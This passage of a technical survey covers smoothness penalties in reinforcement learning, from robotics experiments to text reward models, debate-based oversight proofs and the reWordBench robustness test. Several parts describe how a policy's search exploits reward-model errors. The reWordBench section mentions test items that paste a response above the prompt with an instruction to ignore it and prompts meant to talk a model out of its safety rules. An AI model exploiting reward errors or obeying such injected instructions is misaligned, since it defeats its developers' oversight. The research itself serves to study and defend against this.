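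The published proof contains the false claim that actions worse than the best by ε or more have a combined probability of at most ε. But with two actions whose values differ by exactly ε, the softmax gives the worse one a probability of 1/3. The theorem still holds because softmax probabilities maximise expected Q plus entropy divided by η. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, lies between 0 and log|A|, so the policy loses at most log|A|/η = ε at each step, or ε/(1−γ) in total.

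A further theorem concerns faulty observations and needs no assumption about the environment. Suppose a sensor error shifts the state that the policy sees by up to h at every step. The action probabilities then change by at most L_π · h per step, and after t steps the probabilities of being in each state have drifted by at most t · L_π · h. Adding up the effects with their discount weights gives

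loss ≤ 2 L_π h / (1−γ)²

For L_π = 2, h = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 400, which is uninformative because the scale only runs from −100 to 100.

The two results describe a trade-off, because a policy closer to the best one may have to be steeper, and a steeper policy can lose more to sensor error. With C = |A| log|A| · L_Q, the combined loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ) + 2Ch/(ε(1−γ)²), and this bound is smallest at ε = √(Ch/(1−γ)). Larger sensor errors therefore justify a smoother policy, even though it does worse when the sensors are perfect. Bukharin and colleagues similarly argue that in environments that are not smooth, the best policy may be abrupt, but a smoother one can do better under disturbance because abrupt policies are typically fragile.

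Few environments meet the smoothness conditions exactly. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft's reward changes gradually in flight but jumps when it lands or crashes. Bukharin and colleagues expect such jumps to do little harm because they affect a tiny fraction of the states, but they don't prove it. Simulators without randomness also usually fail the condition on next states. Two nearby states usually lead to different next states, and the ‖·‖₁ distance between the next-state distributions is then 2, however close those next states are. Random disturbances remove the problem by making the distributions overlap.

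Text breaks more of the conditions:

- One changed character can turn a correct program into a broken one, so rewards aren't smooth in any distance based on characters.
- Appending the same token to two different texts gives two different texts, so ‖·‖₁ is always 2. If two prompts lie 0.01 apart, L_P is at least 200. With γ = 0.9 the theorem then lets their values differ by 18 or more, out of a possible 20.
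- The actions are tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000, |A| log|A| is about 541,000.

The theorem on faulty observations can apply to text if someone defines a distance between texts, but it assumes that an error changes only the observation and not the true state. A typing error meets this assumption, but a changed dose may not, because the user could be making a new request.

### How smoothness limits exploitation

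In the earlier best-of-N example, the scores of 64 equally good answers had a standard deviation of 0.10, and the top score was about 0.23 too high. Suppose a smoothness penalty had halved the standard deviation to 0.10. Without the penalty, the standard deviation would be 0.20 and the top score would be about 0.47 too high, so halving the variation halves the excess. To get the same reduction without the penalty, a developer would have to generate about 5 answers instead of 64.

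An added answer that is better by 0.3 and has an accurate score outscores all 64 others only about 1% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 92% of the time when it is 0.1.

A policy in training can search much harder than 64 random draws, but a Lipschitz constant L still limits what it can gain. If every wording lies within distance d of every other, no score can exceed the mean by more than L · d, whatever the search method. The limit applies only to variation among those wordings, not to an error they all share.

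Smoothness can also extend the accuracy of labelled answers to their neighbours, provided that true quality is smooth as well. Suppose the reward model's error on a labelled answer is e, its Lipschitz constant is L, and true quality has constant L_v. At distance d from the labelled answer, the score can have moved by L · d and the quality by L_v · d in the opposite direction, so

error ≤ e + (L + L_v) · d

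With e = 0.05 and both constants equal to 2, the error is at most 0.25 at distance 0.05. At distance 0.5 the bound is 2.05, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1.

### The cost where true values change sharply

When true quality is not smooth, a smooth reward model must be wrong somewhere. Let the true values of two inputs differ by D, let the inputs lie at distance d, and let f have Lipschitz constant L. Going from one true value to the other by way of the two scores covers f's error on one input, the gap between the scores, and f's error on the other input. The gap is at most L · d, so

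D ≤ error₁ + L · d + error₂

The two errors add up to at least D − Ld, and the larger is therefore at least

(D − Ld) / 2

Changing a single character can turn a program worth 1 into one worth 0. With D = 1, d = 0.01 and L = 10, the error on at least one of the two versions is at least (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45. f minimizes the larger error by giving the working version 0.55 and the broken one 0.45. L would have to be at least 90 to bring both errors down to 0.05.

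Those scores still rank the working program first, but under the Bradley-Terry model a lead of 0.1 means it is preferred with a probability of only 0.52, and a small error from another source can reverse the ranking. The error may also be split very unevenly between working and broken programs. If nine programs in ten in the training data work, the scores that minimize average squared error within the limit are 0.91 for working programs and 0.81 for broken ones. The reward model then looks accurate on average even though it gives broken programs high scores.

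A penalty has the same effect, but gradually, as its weight increases. If both versions are labelled and the squared difference between their scores has weight λ, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1/(1 + 2λ). At λ = 10, that difference is 0.048 and the error on each version is 0.476.

Small edits can matter in legal texts as well as in software. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites laws and contracts in which a misplaced comma cost companies and governments millions. If someone declares two versions that differ only in such a comma equivalent, d is zero and the error is at least D/2 for every L. How far a model should trade sensitivity for invariance therefore depends on whether the chosen similarity measure is right.

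The bound disappears when the two true values are equal. In *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for models that answer questions about images. If several views of an image share one correct answer, any policy can be made perfectly consistent without changing its average accuracy, by averaging its answer probabilities over the views and using that average for every view. A model that is right 80% of the time on the original image and 40% on a rotated copy would then be right 60% of the time on both. So consistency across truly equivalent inputs need not reduce accuracy, but this kind of averaging doesn't increase it either. For a reward model, by contrast, averaging the scores of equivalent wordings lowers the mean squared error by the variance of those scores.

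### Why a penalty can't work alone

The disagreement terms for slopes, neighbours and pairs are all zero for a function that gives every input the same output. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) studied how to classify people fairly, for instance when a company decides which credit card to advertise to whom. They imposed a Lipschitz condition, which requires that the outcome probabilities of two people differ by no more than the distance between those people. They noted that some classifier always meets this condition, even if the distance is badly chosen, because a classifier can give everybody the same probabilities. Their framework therefore uses a loss function to choose among the classifiers that meet the condition.

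Zou and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for reinforcement learning. If a model receives a reward of 1 whenever its answers to an image and to a transformed copy agree, a policy that gives the same answer to every input always receives the full reward, even if that answer is always wrong and its accuracy is zero.

They remove this optimum by correctness-gating: the model earns the consistency bonus only when both answers are correct as well as consistent. If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a correct answer on the two views, the quantity to maximise becomes

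½(p₀ + p₁) + λ p₀ p₁

The product p₀p₁ rises with both probabilities, so it is largest at p₀ = p₁ = 1, and giving the same wrong answer on both views earns no bonus. The product also puts more weight on improving the weaker view. With λ = 0.5, p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.4, the weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 on improving p₁ and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 on improving p₀. Without the bonus, both weights would be 0.5.

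Zou and colleagues also compared the rewards on a seven-billion-parameter model. Its benchmark average was 54.9 with ordinary training, 55.2 with the ungated bonus, which rewards agreement alone, 55.4 with both views but no bonus, and 57.5 with the gated bonus. The model didn't collapse to a constant answer under the ungated bonus, so a bad optimum can exist without training reaching it. The size of the gated bonus's advantage is uncertain because other weights gave averages between 56.0 and 56.4, and because the results table lists identical hallucination scores for the gated and ungated versions, which looks like a copying error.

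Gating requires a way to check answers. Geometry problems have one, but developers use reward models mainly where no such check exists. In those cases, the human labels have to rule out the constant function, and they cover only some of the inputs.

### Smooth fitting takes more parameters

Human labels are noisy because raters disagree with each other and with themselves. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model which fits such noise smoothly needs far more parameters than one which merely fits it. Let there be n training examples with d-dimensional inputs, and let p be the number of parameters. Under three conditions, every function in the model class whose training error is clearly below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

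√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise level it gets. The conditions are:

1. The function's output changes at a limited rate as the parameters change, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function of the input stays close to its average on nearly all inputs, as happens with high-dimensional Gaussian data.
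3. The labels contain noise that the inputs don't explain.

The idea of the proof is simplest with random labels of +1 and −1. A function that fits them must be near +1 on about half the examples and near −1 on the rest, but isoperimetry keeps a smooth function close to a single value. The chance that a given function with constant L fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

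With 100,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, fitting the labels takes on the order of 100,000 parameters, and fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about 100 million. With one million parameters, the constant is on the order of 10. Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters can be enough, by constructing a function with one smooth bump around each example.

It is unclear how far this applies to a real reward model, because the factor d depends on isoperimetry, which nobody has established for text embeddings. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that condition. Peter (2026) explains in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* that this leaves a bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded inputs, which does not rule out a smooth model once there are more parameters than examples. Peter also shows that the original rate still holds when each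 input depends on the one before, as successive states do in reinforcement learning. His version gives explicit constants, including a division by 512 that reduces the 10 in the example to less than 0.02. He did not try to optimise these constants, so the law is more informative about how the required size grows than about the size itself.

The law doesn't apply to training that stops at the noise level, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. For a reward model, this means smoothness conflicts with memorising the raters' disagreements, which a developer has no reason to do. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee smoothness. Peter cites work on one type of network that stays fragile at any size.

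Bukharin and colleagues prove that a network can approximate a smooth target while staying almost as smooth as the target, but their bound on the network's size grows exponentially with the input dimension. For a target with two bounded derivatives in 10 dimensions, the bound for an error of 0.1 is on the order of 10¹⁰ parameters.

### Stability in proofs about oversight

Some proposals for supervising AI systems also rely on a smoothness assumption. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer too complex for a person to check, and the person judges only a small part of the argument. The 2023 proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues treats human judgements as random and assumes that a small change in their probabilities changes the probability of the final verdict by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The assumption limits sensitivity to judgements rather than to characters of text,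 so it can hold even when a comma changes a contract's meaning.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make a similar assumption for a protocol in which one system breaks a claim into subclaims and another assigns each a probability. They call an argument stable if small changes in those probabilities don't have a large effect on the truth of the main claim. An argument that requires 100 independent steps to all be right is unstable, because its conclusion has a probability of 0.90 if each step has a probability of 0.999, but only 0.37 if each has 0.99. An argument that code works because it passes many overlapping tests can be stable, since the conclusion doesn't depend on any single test.

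In this protocol, stability affects usefulness but not safety. If the only efficient arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. An honest estimator can still defeat a false claim on average, whether or not the argument for it is stable. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The corrected version uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

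Whether real arguments are stable is an empirical matter. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that researchers may be unable to prove stability for their algorithms. It calls for experiments on how small perturbations affect oversight protocols in practice, a question on which the institute knows of no earlier work.

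## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

A robot's state is a list of measurements, such as joint angles and velocities, and states with similar numbers usually describe similar physical situations. Smoothness penalties are therefore more likely to help here than on text. Results are also easy to check, because the simulator supplies the true reward and records every command. Most of the experiments below use MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Ant. Hopper's policy takes 11 numbers as input and outputs 3 motor commands, while the Humanoid's takes 376 and outputs 17. The usual score is the return, the total reward in one episode.

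Reinforcement learning often produces policies that reverse their commands many times a second. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) point out that these reversals wear out real hardware and can be dangerous. Methods for reducing the reversals differ mainly in which states they treat as similar.

### Searching around each state

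*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats two states as similar if they lie within a small radius of each other. Its method, SR²L, applies the worst-case-neighbour penalty to each state s that the policy visits, with s̃ as the worst neighbour. Shen, Li and colleagues added it to two standard algorithms, TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy, and DDPG, which trains a policy to choose the actions that a critic scores highest. In DDPG the policy outputs a single action, so the penalty is the squared difference between the actions at s and s̃. In TRPO it outputs a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ, and the penalty becomes ‖μ(s) − μ(s̃)‖² / σ². Training also adjusts σ, so the policy can lower this penalty by acting more randomly as well as by reacting less to the state.

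Each update runs ten steps of gradient search for the worst neighbour. Shen and colleagues trained ten policies per method and task, each for 500,000 simulated time steps. On every task they plot for TRPO, the penalty raised the average return and reduced the variation between the ten runs. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah the gain came mainly from the worst runs, while on Walker and Ant the best runs improved too.

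Shen and colleagues then disturbed the observations of trained policies, either at random or with the same gradient search that the penalty uses. In both cases, the return fell more slowly for the penalised policies. The adversarial test favours SR²L because it repeats the disturbance from training, but the random test does not. However, they tuned only the radius and penalty weight and left the other settings at the software's defaults, so the penalised versions had tuning that the baselines lacked. They also didn't measure how smooth the resulting policies were.

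### From fixed noise to the robot's own movement

CAPS, which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the search and targets jerky motion directly. It has one term for consecutive moments and one for random neighbours:

R = λ_T · ½‖μ(s_t) − μ(s_{t+1})‖² + λ_S · ½‖μ(s_t) − μ(s̃)‖²

Here s_t is the state at time t, and s̃ is that state plus normally distributed noise. Under the first term, two states count as similar if one follows the other, however far apart their measurements are.

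Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, found faults in smoothness penalties that combine a time term with a noise term. The time term links each action to the next along the whole trajectory, so in the extreme case it produces a policy that gives the same action everywhere. The noise term has a fixed scale that the developer must set for each task, and it penalises distant neighbours as strongly as close ones.

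L2C2 sets the range of neighbouring states by how far the robot's state moves in one time step. If the state changes from s to s′, it samples neighbours from a box centred on s with s′ at one corner. Suppose a joint angle moves from 0.50 to 0.52 radians while its velocity rises from 1.0 to 1.4 radians per second. The box then runs from 0.48 to 0.52 in angle and from 0.6 to 1.4 in velocity. CAPS with a noise level of 0.2 would typically shift both numbers by about 0.2, which is ten times the change in angle but half the change in velocity.

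L2C2 also divides the penalty by the distance to the neighbour. In Kobayashi's settings, the weight is 1 at s and 0.01 at the edge of the box. The distance is the largest displacement in any coordinate, as a fraction of the box, so it tends to be large when there are many coordinates. With ten coordinates it averages 10/11, where the weight is about 0.011, so most neighbours get a weight close to the minimum. L2C2 also measures disagreement between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance, which can't exceed 1.

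Kobayashi compared the methods on four tasks in PyBullet, another physics simulator, and added noise to the observations. He trained each method 18 times per task and tested each resulting policy for 100 episodes. The table gives average returns, with the average change between consecutive actions in brackets.

| Penalty | Swing-up | Reacher | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 650 (0.084) | 14.7 (0.132) | 1,562 (0.157) | 2,724 (0.635) |
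| CAPS | 240 (0.026) | −1.6 (0.003) | 762 (0.004) | 911 (0.002) |
| L2C2 | 694 (0.075) | 15.4 (0.096) | 2,092 (0.174) | 2,763 (0.531) |

In Kobayashi's comparison on four tasks, CAPS made the policies so smooth that they could hardly do the tasks. In the swing-up task, a cart has to swing a pole upright with large movements and then balance it with small ones, and CAPS policies couldn't switch from one to the other. The comparison overstates the problem, however, because Kobayashi used one set of values from the published CAPS code for all four tasks, whereas the original CAPS experiments used settings tuned for each task.

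L2C2 itself had more modest results, reducing action changes by between 11% and 27% on three tasks. On Hopper the changes grew, which Kobayashi attributes to the policy finding a different and better way of hopping. On Ant, the task with the most motors, the penalty sometimes suppressed exploration and delayed learning or made it fail.

### Telling a zigzag from a steady turn

A car that turns steadily into a bend changes its steering as much from moment to moment as one that wobbles. The time term in CAPS penalises both equally. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalise changes in the rate of change:

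R = ‖(a_t − a_{t−1}) − (a_{t+1} − a_t)‖

where a_t is the action at time t. A policy could still lower this by making every action change small, which would bring back excessive smoothness. Their method, Grad-CAPS, counters this by dividing the penalty by the overall displacement, a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}. Because the quotient becomes enormous when the displacement is close to zero, they limit the factor by multiplying by tanh(1/displacement) instead, which never exceeds 1.

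The table shows how each step treats two zigzags and two steady turns.

| Two successive action changes | Sum of sizes, as CAPS counts them | Change in rate | Divided by displacement | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| +3, +2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| +0.3, −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| +0.3, +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Division makes the penalty independent of the scale of the actions, but the limit undoes this for small changes. In the last two rows, the final penalty is almost the same as it would be without division.

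Lee and colleagues left out random neighbours because the time term had mattered much more in the CAPS experiments. They first trained policies with SAC, a widely used algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy, to follow a square wave and a cosine wave. The score is the negative of the tracking error, so higher is better. On the cosine wave it was −16.6 without a penalty, −20.7 with CAPS and −14.2 with Grad-CAPS. The average action changes were 0.29, 0.09 and 0.17 respectively, so CAPS was the smoothest, though it tracked worst. Grad-CAPS followed the waves about equally well at penalty weights from 0.05 to 3, while CAPS zigzagged at low weights and flattened the waves at high ones.

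The experiments also covered four algorithms on four simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Grad-CAPS had the highest return in 13 of the 16 combinations of algorithm and task, though often by less than one per cent. It had smaller action changes than the unpenalised policy in 12, but neither Grad-CAPS nor CAPS reliably made the actions smoother. For example, when DDPG learned to swing up and balance a pole, CAPS raised the average action change from 0.013 to 0.081.

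On harder tasks with SAC, the returns were:

| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13,060 | 7,530 | 917 |
| CAPS | 10,126 | 7,076 | 932 |
| Grad-CAPS | 13,092 | 8,014 | 942 |

On HalfCheetah, CAPS lowered action changes by 39% and the return by 22%, while Grad-CAPS lowered action changes by 10% and preserved the return. On Humanoid, Grad-CAPS lowered action changes by 34%, compared with 39% for CAPS, and had a higher return than either alternative. The racing result comes from training and testing on a single track.

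### Neighbours from the environment's own randomness

Kwak and Hwang object that both CAPS and L2C2 use artificially generated neighbouring states. A random combination of joint angles and velocities may never occur on a real trajectory, so training may smooth the policy at states that don't matter. Their method, ASAP, treats states as similar if the same previous state could have led to them. For example, a robot that takes a step on slightly uneven ground might end up in any of several nearby postures, and ASAP treats all of these as similar.

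Next states that differ only because of the random disturbance are provably close together under two conditions. The disturbance must have size at most b, and the next state must change by at most K times any change in the disturbance. Two disturbances can then differ by at most 2b, so the resulting states can differ by at most 2Kb.

Training sees only one of the possible next states, so ASAP learns the average action over the others. It adds a second output to the policy network, a predictor that estimates from the previous state which action the policy will take next. The loss has three added terms:

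1. The spatial term, ‖π(s_t) − p(s_{t−1})‖², pulls the policy's action towards the prediction p, which it holds fixed.
2. The prediction term has the same formula but holds the action fixed and moves the prediction.
3. The time term comes from Grad-CAPS.

The proof compares next states that follow the same previous action, but the predictor isn't given that action. If the policy explores by acting randomly, the predictor averages over the results of different actions, which may be further apart than the bound allows. In a simulator without randomness, an action taken in a given state leads to only one next state, so the neighbourhood in the proof is a single point. The spatial term then mainly discourages actions that are hard to predict one step ahead, which may still be useful, but for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

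Kwak and Hwang tested ASAP on six tasks with SAC and with PPO, an algorithm that limits each policy update. Their smoothness score adds up the frequencies present in the commands, weighted by their strength, so lower is smoother. These are the PPO results on the three walking and hopping tasks, with return first and the smoothness score in brackets:

| Penalty | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
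| none | 1,434 (1.50) | 2,902 (1.71) | 2,654 (1.76) |
| CAPS | 2,185 (1.26) | 2,362 (0.28) | 2,179 (0.57) |
| L2C2 | 1,393 (1.46) | 2,345 (1.34) | 2,014 (1.69) |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,419 (1.12) | 2,737 (0.19) | 1,967 (0.34) |
| ASAP | 2,574 (1.09) | 2,691 (0.18) | 3,128 (0.35) |

Here CAPS does much better than L2C2 on Ant and about as well on Hopper, the reverse of Kobayashi's result. With SAC, L2C2 made the commands rougher than training without a penalty did on four of the six tasks. The original comparison between CAPS and L2C2 therefore seems to have depended heavily on settings. The returns in this table have standard deviations between about 630 and 1,200, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

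It is also unclear how much the new neighbourhood adds to the time term. Kwak and Hwang report that adding it to Grad-CAPS lowers the smoothness score by 26% on Hopper and 36% on Walker. But Grad-CAPS alone scores 0.241 and 0.541 in that comparison and 0.193 and 0.342 in the main results, perhaps because the weights differed. Compared with the main Grad-CAPS scores, ASAP is only 7% smoother on Hopper and no smoother on Walker, though its return on Walker is much higher. Kwak and Hwang also print the time term with tanh(displacement) in the denominator, which keeps the division for small changes and drops it for large ones, the opposite of Lee and colleagues' version.

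A separate experiment better isolates the effect of the neighbourhood. Kwak and Hwang fine-tuned already trained SAC policies towards the predictions of a separately trained predictor. The smoothness score fell by 15% on average across the environments they tested, and the return hardly changed.

ASAP could also smooth too much. With PPO, it lowered the return on Hopper from 2,902 to 2,691, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to smoothing where the robot needs to change its action quickly. They add that a noisier environment makes the neighbourhood larger and the constraint less suitable, and suggest adjusting the weight of the spatial term in response.

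Adding ASAP to LipsNet, a policy network with a built-in limit on its slope, lowered the smoothness score from 0.838 to 0.381 on Hopper and from 0.915 to 0.485 on Walker, and raised the return on both. The penalty evidently removes much of the oscillation that the built-in limit leaves.

### Smoothness in learned rewards

The closest equivalent of a reward model in this field comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without access to a reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network estimates the probability p(s, a) that a state and action came from the expert. The policy receives the reward −log(1 − p(s, a)), which increases as the discriminator rates the policy's behavior more likely to be the expert's. Both networks train at the same time.

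Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied the off-policy version, which saves simulator time by reusing old experience. They penalised the discriminator's slope:

R = average over (s, a) of (‖∇p(s, a)‖ − k)²

This pulls the slope towards k instead of towards zero. A version that penalised only slopes above k worked about as well, which suggests that the upper limit is what matters. However, the penalty acts on the slope of the probability, not of the reward. The reward's slope is the probability's slope divided by 1 − p, so at p = 0.99 the reward is 100 times steeper.

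The experiments used six MuJoCo tasks and up to ten demonstrations, each cut to about 50 recorded steps. Without regularisation, the agent collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation of the discriminator helped slightly, and adding random variation to the expert labels helped considerably more, but neither brought the agent close to the expert. With the gradient penalty, the agent performed nearly as well as the expert. The easiest task, a double pendulum, was the only one without a large gap.

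Blondé and colleagues explain this through overfitting. A discriminator that memorises a few demonstrations gives high rewards at those exact points and low rewards around them. The critic learns partly from its own predictions at the next state, so these peaks carry over into its value estimates, which the policy then learns to maximise. On-policy methods, which use only fresh experience, can instead sum rewards over a long stretch of behaviour, so a single peak matters less. The on-policy experiments fit this account, because the agent learned well without the penalty on all five tasks. The penalty slowed learning on Ant and HalfCheetah but helped on Hopper, Walker and especially Humanoid.

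The claim that smoothness is necessary has since weakened. Blondé and colleagues discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, in which methods that explicitly limit the slope were always among the best. But ordinary remedies for overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, often matched them. Blondé and colleagues reply that these remedies also encourage smoothness indirectly. That may be true, but then the results don't show whether the agent needs a smooth reward or only a discriminator that hasn't memorised its examples.

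#### How reward slopes accumulate

Blondé and colleagues also prove bounds on how fast the value function can change when the reward is Lipschitz, and they warn that variations in the reward can compound over time. Chaudhary (2021), in *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies*, gives a short version of such a bound. Let the cost (the negative of the reward) have Lipschitz constant L_c, and let the distance between two states grow by a factor of at most L_p per time step under the same actions. If γL_p < 1, the optimal value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most

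L_c / (1 − γL_p)

In an environment without randomness, two states that start at distance d are at most L_p^t · d apart after t steps, so their costs then differ by at most L_c · L_p^t · d. Multiplying by the discount γ^t and summing over all steps gives the formula. Unlike the earlier bound for smooth environments, this one applies in simulators without randomness, because it depends on the distance between next states.

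With γ = 0.99 and L_p = 0.9, the value function can be up to about 9 times as steep as the reward. With L_p = 1 it can be up to 100 times as steep, and with L_p = 1.02 the bound no longer exists. A pole balanced upright is an example of the last case, because small differences in its angle grow as it falls. Smooth rewards therefore don't guarantee smooth values for robots that are hard to balance.

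Chaudhary's method, SPaCIL, penalises both the cost and the policy during on-policy imitation. The policy penalty is close to that of SR²L. The cost penalty uses a mixture of the expert's and the agent's trajectories and looks for the nearby state s̃ that maximises

‖c(s, π(s)) − c(s, π(s̃))‖

As written, the penalty compares the cost of two actions in the same state s. It therefore limits how steeply the cost depends on the action, but does not directly limit how steeply it depends on the state.

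To measure smoothness, Chaudhary searched around each visited state for the largest ratio of action change to state change. On all five tasks, the average ratio was lower with SPaCIL than with ordinary adversarial imitation. For example, it was 35.6 compared with 117.3 on Walker, and 7.8 compared with 12.9 on Hopper. On these two tasks, the SPaCIL policy was also smoother than the expert it learned from.

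In an ablation on Hopper, the policy penalty accounted for nearly all the smoothing. Without it, the ratio stayed between 68 and 78 whatever the weight of the cost penalty. With it, the ratio was about 10 at a policy weight of 0.001, about 1 at 0.1, and below 0.001 at weights of 1 and 10, where the action barely depends on the state. Smoothing only the cost gave the highest return in the ablation, 3,715, but a very rough policy. Chaudhary concludes that the two penalties need to be balanced carefully. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the ratio with both weights at zero was 68 in the ablation but 12.9 for the unpenalised method in the main comparison.

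### Smoothness in critics

Chen and colleagues penalised the critic's slope to protect a policy against errors in the simulator's physics. If the critic is smooth, these errors change its estimates only slightly.

Shen and colleagues tested a critic penalty alongside their policy penalty. The critic penalty compares the critic's values for the same action at state s and at the worst nearby state. In their plots, DDPG with either penalty achieved better returns than DDPG without one and was more robust to disturbed observations.

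L2C2 normally smooths both the policy and the value function, but Kobayashi at first found little benefit from the value penalty. Removing it changed the returns from 694 to 707 on the swing-up task and from 2,092 to 1,999 on Hopper. He suggests that his value function was already stable because it averaged five estimates and learned from a slowly changing copy of itself. To test this, he made the copy change faster on the swing-up task. The average return was then 376 with the value penalty and, on the most likely reading of a misprinted sentence, 284 without it. Only runs with the penalty exceeded 800, the level that indicates success. The value penalty may therefore substitute for other stabilising techniques and add little where developers already use them.

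Some standard algorithms smooth the critic without an explicit penalty. TD3, a successor to DDPG, adds noise to the next action when it calculates the critic's training target, so that similar actions receive similar values. Blondé and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a penalty that limits how sharply the critic's value changes with the action. They used this noise in all their main experiments, so their unpenalised agents failed despite having a partly smoothed critic.

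### Physical robots

The results above all come from simulators, and the most realistic are from Kwak and Hwang's tests in Isaac-Lab, a robotics simulator in which they varied the physics at random and added sensor noise. When a simulated Franka arm had to reach a target, ASAP reduced the average position error from 0.90 to 0.62 cm and the smoothness score, where lower is smoother, by 31%. The commands also became smoother when a simulated hand turned a cube and when a four-legged robot walked on rough ground, with little change in return. When the arm had to lift a cube, the average return was similar, but its standard deviation rose from 15 to 32. Kwak and Hwang think the penalty restricted exploration in some runs, so those policies never learned the task properly. They compared ASAP only with plain PPO here, so the tests don't show whether a simpler penalty would have done as well.

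Mysore and colleagues flew a real quadrotor drone with controllers trained using CAPS and reported that smoother control cut its power consumption by almost 80%. The papers that introduced L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP contain no comparable evidence. They cite wear and energy use as reasons for smoothing, but they measure the commands sent to the motors rather than the motors' wear or energy use.

### Why these results don't carry over to text

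The definitions of similarity that worked best on robots rely on facts about physical motion. L2C2 requires coordinates in which a point between two states represents a situation roughly halfway between them, and sentences have no such midpoint. The time term in CAPS assumes that consecutive actions should be similar, but a language model's actions are tokens, and good writing rarely uses the same token twice in a row.

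ASAP's definition of similarity doesn't require coordinates, so a developer could apply it to a conversation. Two replies from a user would count as similar if both could follow the same question. "Yes" and "no" would then be similar as answers to "Are you allergic to penicillin?", and the penalty would push a medical chatbot to respond to both in the same way. A robot's possible next states are close together because the disturbances are small, whereas a user's possible replies can call for very different responses.

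Even with a plain physical distance between inputs, several of these penalties lowered performance. The researchers noticed because the simulator's return fell, and they could then reduce the penalty's weight or redefine which inputs counted as neighbours. Developers of reward models for text usually lack such an independent measure, so a penalty that treats the wrong inputs as similar could go unnoticed for longer. These experiments can't show how often that would happen, because their inputs already had a usable distance.

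## Experiments on reward models for text

Text has no simulator to supply a true reward, so researchers test reward models for text on pairs of responses whose correct order is already known. RewardBench, a standard test of this kind, contains 2,985 pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, chat in which the better response is harder to identify ("Chat Hard"), safety, and reasoning. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. By early 2025 some reward models had reached 95%. reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues released in March 2025, tests whether reward models keep that accuracy when the wording of the pairs changes.

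### What rewording does to accuracy

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to the RewardBench pairs, in three groups.

| Group | Examples | How they tried to keep the meaning or the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | ten quotation marks on each side of a text; spaces around punctuation; "and true is true" repeated five times; the better response pasted above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it | fixed wording, written by hand |
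| Natural noise | paraphrases by the language model Llama-3-70B; five rounds of translation into Spanish and back; conversion to speech and back; typing errors; look-alike characters; one deleted word | for translation, speech and deletion, a similarity of at least 0.7 between sentence embeddings |
| Changes for one subject | shorter variable names in Python programs; misleading comments in code; swapped answer formats in mathematics; prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules | the program still works the same way, or the same response is still better |

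A change such as adding extra quotation marks can justifiably lower a response's score, so the test applies most changes to both responses and checks only whether the better one still scores higher.

Some of these safeguards are weak. A similarity threshold of 0.7 could let through a sentence that has lost the word "not". One of the code transformations adds "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. The programs behave as before, but the comments give a reviewer some reason to mark the correct one down. The measured drops therefore reflect both faults in the reward models and an unknown number of faulty test items.

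The ten reward models tested were among the best on RewardBench. Seven output a score and had between 3 billion and about 30 billion parameters. The other three were language models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that compare two responses and pick the better one. All ten lost accuracy, regardless of size or type. More adversarial changes usually caused larger losses and often pushed accuracy below 50%, but natural noise also caused large drops.

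In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one has it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. Part of the original accuracy evidently came from recognising the format.

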